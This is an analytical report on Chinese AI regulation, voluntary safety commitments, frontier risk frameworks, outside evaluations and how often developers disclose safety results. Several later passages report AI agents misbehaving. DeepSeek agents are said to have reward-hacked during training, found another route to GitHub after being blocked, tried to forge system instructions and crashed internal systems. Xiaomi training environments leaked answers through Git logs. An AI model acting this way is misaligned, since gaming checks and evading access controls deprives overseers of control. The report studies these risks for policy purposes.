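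The Standardization Administration of China classifies GB/T 45654-2025 as a "recommended" standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. The standard still matters because one of its stated purposes is to support the compulsory filing procedure. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise expected that the standard might become binding in practice.

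The standard sorts 31 safety risks into five groups. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them, with more questions for the first two groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Fewest test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, sex, age or health | 50 |
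| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Companies look for these risks with a library of at least 10,000 keywords, classification models (software that sorts text into categories), and human reviewers. They should update the library every week, but it has to cover only the first two groups of risks. Bit Wise takes this as further evidence that political content is the regulators' main concern.

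The standard's main text sets two numerical requirements. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", as is the list of risks. In the 2024 document, the list was "normative", meaning part of the requirements. The change may matter little in practice, since a company cannot work out its pass rate without the list.

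The drafters of the national standard also made two more important deletions. In 2024 TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people would use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test to this warning. The drafters removed the warning, and such dangers now appear mainly in TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. They also removed a clause requiring any company that built its service on someone else's foundation model to choose one already on file. According to Bit Wise, some readers had taken the clause as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some Chinese lawyers thought that enough additional training would make such a model acceptable.

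The Standardization Administration of China also included security measures that Western developers would recognise. Companies must regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. They must also audit their code, watch for malicious input and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

The standard refers to a companion document for detailed rules on training data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft of that document as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. China finalised the text in April 2025, but CSET had not found a full public copy of the final version when it published its translation.

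### A worked example: testing a new chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English. It starts with the training data. The standard lets the company choose the size of the first sample, so the start-up takes 1,000 pages from a web forum and finds prohibited material on 51 of them. Because 5.1% is above the standard's 5% limit, the start-up can't use the forum. If it had found 50 such pages, it could have collected the data but would still have had to filter it.

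Next the start-up writes its test questions. Besides the bank of 2,000, it needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the chatbot must discuss these subjects acceptably rather than avoid them. All three banks have to cover both languages, and the start-up should update them every month.

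The table gives the appendix's tests with the smallest sample allowed for each.

| Test | Sample | Score needed | The company fails with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 161 bad items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% clean | More than 2% bad items |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 101 bad answers |
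| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 101 bad answers |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 16 answers |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 16 refusals |

The start-up's data is clean enough. Human reviewers accept 940 of the chatbot's first 1,000 answers and the software accepts 920 of the second 1,000, so it passes both tests. These scores are for the model's own output, before any outside filtering. The chatbot also refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it refuses 17 of the 300 ordinary questions, or 5.7%, which is too many. Under the appendix's method, one missed target makes the model's output non-compliant. The start-up has to retrain the chatbot and test it again, and must repeat the assessment after every important update.

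A model can pass the test even if it handles one type of danger badly. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all of those badly and everything else well would still score about 97.5%. To find out how the model handles terrorism, a regulator would need the results for that category.

The tests also consist of single questions and answers. Bit Wise points out that the draft did not require red-teaming, so a model could pass and still answer a forbidden question that a user rephrased as academic research. The final standard uses the same method. Commercial Chinese chatbots are harder to fool than this suggests, because companies also screen what users type and what the model writes, and usually close a chat after a refusal. Those protections are part of the service, so a downloaded model does not include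 them.

### Filing and enforcement

The company runs all these tests itself or hires someone to run them. According to Bit Wise, people in the Chinese industry said almost nobody had hired an outside tester. The company then sends the regulator its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials get access to the model before its release and run their own tests, so a company can meet the whole standard and still not receive approval. The Californian and European laws on frontier models do not require official approval before release.

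These official tests may be stricter than the published ones. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, said provincial offices of the CAC often demanded higher scores than the standard requires. It recommended at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial reason to make compliance sound difficult, but its advice is consistent with what Bit Wise describes.

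The regulator can also delay a whole industry's products. According to Reuters, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the Interim Measures. They released several major products after the rules took effect that August. The delay was longer than any that an American safety framework is known to have caused, but it happened because the rules were unfinished, not because a particular model had a dangerous ability.

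Enforcement looks weaker for training data. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the duties to trace data and respect intellectual property were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could train on forbidden data and conceal it. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba asked for looser control of training data, with more of the restrictions applied to model outputs. In its introduction to the finished standard from the Standardization Administration of China, CSET says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures while companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

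This unevenness arises because officials can ask a chatbot a forbidden question and read the answer, but cannot easily check billions of documents. If Chinese regulators ever required tests for dangerous capabilities, compliance would be even harder to check, because a company can make a model look weaker than it is by testing it badly.

### Later rules, from labels to agents

Since 2025 the government has added rules for particular products and risks. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao (2026) sees a shift from broad principles to detailed, operational rules. The new rules differ a good deal in legal force.

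| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-generated content | In force from 1 September 2025 | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force from 1 January 2026 | Binding, though its AI clause adds no new duty |
| Ethics review of AI projects | Issued 2 April 2026 | Binding |
| Human-like interaction services | Issued 10 April 2026, in force from 15 July | Binding |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Government policy, with binding standards to follow |
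| Safety standard for AI agents | Project approved by July 2026 | None yet; mandatory once issued |
| General AI law | Drafts by legal scholars | None |

The labelling rules build on Article 12 of the Interim Measures, which already required labels on images and video. Providers must now add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks above these rules, but AI Safety in China reported that the law's new clause on AI confirmed the government's attention to the subject without introducing any legal requirement.

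The rules on human-like services deal with companion chatbots. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the final text with the draft of December 2025 and finds that the CAC and four other agencies relaxed the rules for business but tightened them for children. The final rules apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tools such as tutoring bots. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal, while the final version requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and get in touch with a guardian or emergency contact. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They also need parental consent for users under 14 and must provide separate modes for different age groups.

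The May 2026 policy on agents moves further from regulating content. Reuters reports that, besides blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, developers should guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know what an agent decides on its own and should keep the final say. The policy is also a plan for growth. *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, from the Chinese news outlet City News Service, mentions a goal of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. High-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves. These tiers depend on where people use an agent, so an unusually capable agent in a low-risk field would stay in the lighter tier.

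Much of the detail depends on standards still in preparation. AI Safety in China attributes the urgency of this work to OpenClaw, an AI agent whose rapid spread in China early in 2026 led several government agencies to issue security warnings. On 20 March TC260 created a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 later published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data or the unauthorised use of tools, but the proposed measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in its work.

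*China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported on 30 July that standard setters had published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and had recently approved a project to write a mandatory standard. Companies could not treat such a standard as advice, whereas GB/T 45654-2025 is, at least formally, voluntary.

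### The AI law that China does not have

China has no general AI law comparable to the European Union's AI Act, but legal scholars have been drafting one on their own initiative. In the spring of 2026, two established groups gave extreme risks more prominence. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to their model law that would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. According to AI Safety in China, the changes would also extend these duties to AI agents. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law called for technical safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

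A third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page draft on 9 April 2026. It would ban some uses of AI, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and put stricter duties on high-risk activities. AI Safety in China explains that most of these activities are high-risk because of the field they occur in, such as courts, hiring or healthcare. The draft also mentions systems with "capabilities" for large-scale dissemination, automated decisions or social mobilisation. This is closer to regulating what a model can do, but the listed capabilities mainly concern reaching and influencing people and do not include hacking or virology.

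None of these texts has official standing, and opinion within China is divided. That April, two articles in state media argued that it was too early for a unified law and that one would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Zhang Linghan, who led the draft from the China University of Political Science and Law, has denied that the project is stalling. In essays reported by AI Safety in China, she argued that the government was moving towards amending many existing laws, such as the road traffic law, instead of rushing a single statute. In October 2026 Concordia AI was still covering expert drafts.

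### Models that stay inside the company

Because of the exemption in Article 2, the Interim Measures do not cover a frontier model's development before public release, when dangerous abilities may first appear. OpenAI found Astra's hacking ability while the model was still in development, and restricted its own staff's work on the model. A Chinese company that made the same discovery would have no duty under the Interim Measures to pause, tighten its security or tell anyone, as long as it did not offer the model to the mainland public.

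Other laws on data and network security still apply to such a company, and the new rules on ethics review may go further. On 2 April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects. An earlier draft called for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text omits that phrase.

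Ethics review is therefore an exception, since it applies to research even when no public service is offered. Its value for frontier safety depends on standards that CAICT and another state institute plan to write on how committees should assess risk. Unless those standards mention dangerous capabilities, a committee could review privacy and fairness carefully without ever checking whether a model can break into a power grid. A company's own committee also has an interest in letting the project go ahead, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's internal safety group.

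### Weights that people download abroad

The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Someone in Brazil who downloads a Qwen model and runs it on a private server is not using such a service, so on a plain reading the measures do not apply. The developer's filters and its duty to suspend abusive users have no effect on that server.

The gap is smaller for a model's original version, because most Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China. If the chatbot and the download share the same weights, the model goes through the content tests before officials approve the chatbot. Anyone can then retrain the downloaded copy, and no Chinese rule requires a new test unless the result becomes a public service in the mainland. A company that builds such a service must file it in its own name, even though another developer made the original model.

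Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University found that China lacked adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, according to a summary of their paper in *AI Safety in China*. They did not think open models needed regulation urgently, but warned that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They proposed a permanent assessment centre to grade models by capability and by how widely people could distribute them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, suggests that the government may introduce graded rules. By late October 2026 China also had new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI said these did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

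### Dangerous capability as a trigger

The research firm SemiAnalysis has claimed that China's binding rules govern applications rather than model capability. The point about capability is well supported. The duties in the Interim Measures begin when a company offers a service to the public, and the filing duty begins when the service could influence public opinion. Neither depends on how much computing power went into the model or on what it can do. By contrast, the computing power used to train a model can trigger extra duties under European law, and a model's abilities can do so under OpenAI's framework.

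Chinese rules regulate public services and, through them, the content that models learn and produce, so "applications" is too narrow a word for what they cover. The rules affect which data a model learns from, how people label that data and what the company rewards during training. The standard requires companies to use safety as one of the main measures of a model's quality during training, and its 90% test applies to the model's unfiltered output.

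If a Chinese company trained a model like Astra that could find unknown flaws in a hardened browser, the model could still pass every test in GB/T 45654-2025, because the tests check whether answers contain prohibited content. The test questions might include a request to write malware, and the model might refuse it, but the tests would not measure whether the model could have written the malware.

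Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, concluded that the authorities were still concerned mainly with information security and political content, and less with catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control. This was an impression from conversations with Chinese officials and companies. Officials have since warned more openly about loss of control, but these warnings do not oblige companies to run tests.

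The mandatory standard for agents could narrow this gap, depending on which behaviours its drafters include. MLex describes the agent requirements as extending the rules from content and training data to systems that can act autonomously. But a rule about how agents must behave is different from a threshold that applies to any model with a certain ability, whether or not it has been made into an agent.

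It is also unclear what officials would do if a company told them it had built a very dangerous model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines three outcomes for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic at first made available only to selected organisations. The company might release the model with little interference, the government might give ministries and trusted firms access first, or the model might remain hidden in laboratories and ministries. Existing rules would be compatible with any of these.

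Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that the second outcome would fit the filing system best. In its view, regulators could extend the security assessment from content to capability without a new legal theory. They would need standards defining what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file, such as tests of advanced hacking ability. They could then attach access conditions to the registration.

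The Interim Measures partly support this. Article 17 leaves the content of the security assessment to other state rules, and Article 16 lets departments write separate rules for different types and grades of service. New standards could therefore require a company to test for dangerous capabilities before it launches a chatbot. They could not cover a model that the company uses only for its own research, because Article 2 excludes it. To regulate such a model, the government would have to amend the measures or use a different law.

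## What Chinese developers promise and practise

Chinese law does not make companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, so how they handle such capabilities depends mainly on their own promises and habits. They made most of these promises in 2024. In May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. In December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

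### The two commitments of 2024

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared the Seoul text with the one Chinese companies had signed a month earlier. It found similar and sometimes identical wording, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

| Promise | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
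| Red-team models to find severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose what models can and cannot do | Yes | Yes |
| Give staff or a team responsibility for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Support research on the risks of advanced models | Yes | Yes |
| Protect data and critical infrastructure | In less detail | Yes |
| Take safety measures for open-source projects | No specific clause | Yes |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes | No |
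| Say what happens at a threshold, including a halt | Yes | No |

The Seoul signatories made two promises that the Chinese signatories did not. They promised to decide in advance which risks they would not accept and what they would do if a model posed such a risk, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The Seoul and Chinese commitments have converged on procedures such as testing and disclosure, but not on what a company does with a bad result. Suppose red-teaming shows that a new model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. A company that signed the Seoul commitments should already have written down whether it can accept that result and how it will respond. A company that signed the Chinese commitments has carried out the test it promised, but those commitments don't specify any result that should stop the release.

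Singer suggests a political reason for the omission. The Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage, and red lines could have looked too restrictive. This is his inference, not an explanation from the drafters. He also reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had invited Chinese companies before the summit, but most of them stayed away.

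The Chinese commitments may still carry more weight than a private promise. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led work on them, and CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, announced them. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups drew up recommendations and a voluntary pledge that later became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the new commitments also led to binding rules, companies would have to do the testing they have promised, but they would still have no threshold to apply.

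Companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not always fulfil them either. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an essay from the second half of 2025, called compliance "patchy" around the world and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu's safety framework, due by February 2025, is missing from METR's comparison.

### The reissue of 2025 and the Paris call

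The China AI Safety and Development Association released a new version of the Chinese commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five promises, on safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency, stayed the same. The sixth, on frontier safety research, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. A new seventh promise is to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

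The drafters did not define the frontier risks or add a threshold or halting rule. They also removed references to AI agents and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot) from the sixth promise. That deletion looks worse now because agents caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek backed the new version. Concordia AI found that the commitments' website listed the original seventeen companies, which would include DeepSeek, and five new ones. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The accounts could both be correct if the website kept the earlier signatures of companies that took no part in the relaunch. In that case, DeepSeek passed up a chance to renew its promise but did not withdraw it. The five new companies, Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, mainly make phones, network equipment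 and security software, so their signatures would not make up for the absence of a leading AI laboratory.

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carried out their promises, and the website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic, with no detail about what individual companies did. The summaries show that CAICT was following up on the commitments, but outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular company kept its promises.

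An international pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, followed in November 2026. Its signatories agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported that six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies had joined, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. BetaKit did not name the other six companies, so it is unclear whether they include a Chinese developer. The Chinese government had not signed, but neither had the American government, Google or Meta, so not signing does not distinguish Chinese from Western practice. BetaKit also noted that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the pledge.

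### A Chinese framework with red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models that includes the thresholds missing from the industry's commitments. It covers the same steps as a Western frontier safety framework, from identifying a risk to deciding who is responsible for managing it.

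The framework grew out of the "45-degree law", which Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had presented a year earlier. Zhou argued that developers should improve safety roughly in proportion to capability, staying near the diagonal on a graph of the two. He also proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits.

In the framework, a yellow line is an early warning indicator, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the technical report that accompanied version 1.0, describes three zones:

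- In the green zone, below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who can use the model and how.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The lines apply to cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The list is broader than OpenAI's three tracked categories, which leave out persuasion, deception and self-replication.

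The researchers place a model in a zone by considering where people deploy it, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make that harm possible. They applied the method to 18 leading models from China and elsewhere. AI Frontiers considered this a significant step because Chinese institutions had previously done little work on deception or on chemical and biological misuse. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the British government's AI Security Institute.

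No commercial Chinese developer is publicly known to have adopted the framework. Until one does, its requirement to suspend work in the red zone does not bind any company that sells a frontier model. Shanghai AI Laboratory can assess another developer's model and announce that it has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, but the developer decides how to respond. Still, a company that wanted thresholds could use this detailed set by Chinese experts instead of copying an American rival's.

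### What companies did in 2026

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards, according to Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals*. Outsiders can check almost nothing in statements this general. Some companies have given more detail about particular measures.

DeepSeek has described its trouble with reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers intended. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes an early example from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. An agent with access to a computer network can cheat in more damaging ways.

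DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reported in September that, according to a paper by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, the company's agents had begun to exploit loopholes in the training system. Colville adds that DeepSeek's model found another route to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after the company had blocked its access. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, reports that DeepSeek tightened its access controls in response.

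Only DeepSeek can confirm these events and the fix. Its account of the misbehaviour is fairly credible, since a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing failure in its own product. Its claim about the fix needs more support, because access controls can block a route that an agent has already found but do not remove the agent's incentive to cheat. Alibaba's Qwen team made a similar point in June 2026, when it called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

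Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking ability during training. When it introduced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking-related material from both the training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

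The model therefore failed 19.0% of the test, twice the unrestricted version's 9.5%. It still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot reduced the increase in hacking ability between releases but did not prevent it. No outsider had verified the figures when Reuters reported them. Moonshot's approach does have an advantage for an open-weight model. The company can't monitor or restrict people who run their own copies, but every copy lacks the omitted knowledge until someone trains it back in.

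Moonshot also said that it aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest of these examples to a release threshold, but it depends on what other companies have built. If a rival builds a better hacking model, Moonshot can release a more dangerous one than before and still meet its aim. OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, describe fixed abilities.

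The timing makes Moonshot's motives unclear. A week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot may have acted out of concern about misuse, to prepare for the rules, or both.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's main measure was to release GLM-5.3 in stages. In a staged release, a developer gives some users access to a model, or to part of it, before everyone else. The delay can give the developer time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI intended when it held back Astra's strongest hacking tools. A company can also stage a release for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. A staged release is a safety measure in the Western sense only if the developer makes each later stage depend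 on what it learned in the one before.

Z.ai also published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and its website now says future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as evidence that a Chinese company's openness depends on the government, which regulates how companies disclose such flaws. But the government's role in the removal is unclear, and publishing flaws through an official database is not in itself a worse safety practice.

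TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), which relied on the Chinese outlet IT Home, reported in August that ByteDance had created a top-level department for AI data and safety. It ranks alongside Douyin and Seed, the unit that builds ByteDance's models. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

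The department's known duties are narrower than its name suggests. It grew out of a global data team from 2023, and its reported work is finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting data standards and evaluating quality. Clean data can make a model safer, but none of this work resembles testing for dangerous capabilities. Wang's background also suggests a focus on content and user protection more than on loss of control. The new department shows that ByteDance has given data and safety a high rank in the company, but it is weak evidence that ByteDance has a frontier safety team.

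### Checks by outsiders

The clearest case of outside review is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. The report, published on 26 November, covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These areas overlap heavily with those in the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings.

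Those terms protect the assessment from direct interference, and the published findings include some criticism. Concordia AI judged the model less dangerous than the strongest rivals in all five areas, but found that its safeguards weakened considerably under determined attack. A paid assessor may still hope for more work from the client, as auditors do in other industries.

The assessment also covers less than a full safety review. Concordia AI sent requests to the model through DeepSeek's programming interface and studied the answers, but did not inspect how the company had trained it. DeepSeek appears to name versions after their release dates. If so, V4 Pro 0813 came out on 13 August, fifteen weeks before the report, so the published assessment could not have helped outsiders judge whether DeepSeek should release it.

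The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, also a Reuters report, describes 34 evaluations of another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran them in October 2026 without money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. It was freer from commercial pressure than Concordia AI, but it too had to rely on the public interface. Neither group could see what DeepSeek's staff had tested before release.

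CAICT has tested more companies' models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT published assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two of them high-risk. These assessments included detailed tests of models that write code. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, missed them when he concluded in 2025 that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed, and has since corrected himself.

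In February 2026 CAICT expanded the benchmark. AI Safety in China calls version 2.0 the most comprehensive overhaul so far, with new tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A state-affiliated body in China now tests commercial models for some of the risks in Western frameworks, but no rule connects a bad result to a company's decision about release.

### Staff and computing power

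Safety work also requires people and computing power, and public information about both is poor. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community in China whose courses attract AI company employees, so they have better contacts than most outsiders. But they present the number as a rough estimate, and they were seeking donations and partners for a project to fill the gap. The estimate probably leaves out many employees who work on content rules, since those teams do a different job.

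Their conversations with employees suggest that the teams are small partly because project leaders want senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and companies consider delays too expensive. This may already be affecting training. CMLKevin and Sun report that two thirds of the reinforcement-learning environments that Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their Git logs, which record past changes to code. An agent can exploit such a leak to pass a task without solving it, and so learn that cheating works.

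Chinese researchers and executives often blame limited safety testing on a shortage of chips. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, several of them told the Asia Society delegation that American export restrictions harm safety, because a company with little computing power has less to spare for testing. The argument is plausible, since thorough tests of an agent can require many long runs. But the people making it want the restrictions lifted, and more chips would not necessarily go to safety. The same delegation found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than as a research priority of their own.

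Settling the question would require figures on how companies divide their computing power between training and safety work. OpenAI has published one such figure, for its new monitoring, but no Chinese developer is known to have published a comparable one. Tu Jinhao, who interned at DeepSeek around the launch of its R1 model, discussed AI safety on the Chinese podcast *Crossing* in February 2026, but the episode summary includes nothing on how DeepSeek divides its computing power.

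### The elements side by side

The table compares the usual elements of a frontier safety framework with what is publicly known about the leading developers. It covers dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out most of the content rules that Chinese companies must follow.

| Element | Leading Chinese developers | Leading Western developers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | None known in company policies; Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI offer a model | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish their own |
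| Tests before release | Companies say they test regularly; the law requires only content tests | Dangerous-capability evaluations, with selected results in system cards |
| Safeguards | Filters on chatbots, less hacking data at Moonshot, tighter access controls in training at DeepSeek | Refusal training, monitoring, restricted access and security against theft |
| Halt rule | None known; Moonshot has a looser aim for open weights | In some policies, including OpenAI's; Anthropic loosened its own in 2026 |
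| Outside review | Concordia AI at DeepSeek's request; CAICT and Fangcun on their own initiative | Outside assessments of some models; Anthropic's trust can request review of Risk Reports |
| Whistleblower policy | Many companies have none | Varies by company; Californian law protects employees who report catastrophic risks |

The difference is clearest for thresholds and halt rules, where Western companies have made promises that the public can hold them to. It is smaller for safeguards and outside review, and in some respects DeepSeek gave Concordia AI more independence than a company gives its own safety staff. For pre-release testing, the table mainly compares what companies disclose, and a Chinese developer may test more than it reports.

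Whistleblowers matter more where other sources of information are weak. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and American federal law contains no general duty of public disclosure either. In the Hugging Face case, the public first heard of the attack from the victim. Colville argues that victims are a less reliable source of public information in China, where they would also report to the authorities. An employee could then be the only person able to tell outsiders about a serious failure, but many Chinese companies have no policy that explains how to report one or protects employees who do. Reuters found that staff at Chinese developers have not issued the kind of public warnings that staff at American companies have. Chinese employees may have seen less to worry about, or those who are worried may have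 no safe way to speak.

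## What developers publish and how scorecards grade it

Most of what outsiders know about a company's safety testing comes from documents the company chose to release. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis measured how often Chinese companies release such documents. It looked for a published safety result for each of 857 models launched between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Baptista, who covered the study for Reuters, names the nine developers it examined as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

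| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| A result for that specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for that specific model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not explained in press accounts | 13 | 1.5% |

Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a result that a reader could match to the model. The 13 unexplained releases are those left after subtracting the other groups from the total. They may have had safety statements too vague to match to one model, but that is a guess. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share to 5.1%.

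### How the count works

The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis accepted only specific results for a named model, on harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and accepted either a number or a substantive conclusion.

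This definition excludes DeepSeek's general account of how it trains its models. In it, the company says that it runs safety evaluations and red-teaming, and that it combines automated filters with human review to deal with some problems in its data. Arab48 points out that such a description differs from a test result for a particular version. The exclusion is reasonable because the description does not show whether any DeepSeek model passed or failed a test.

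The rule on sizes and variants has a larger effect. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to the other models in its family. If a company tested only its largest model and released it with seven smaller or specialised versions, SemiAnalysis would count one disclosure in eight releases, or 12.5%, while counting by family would give 100%.

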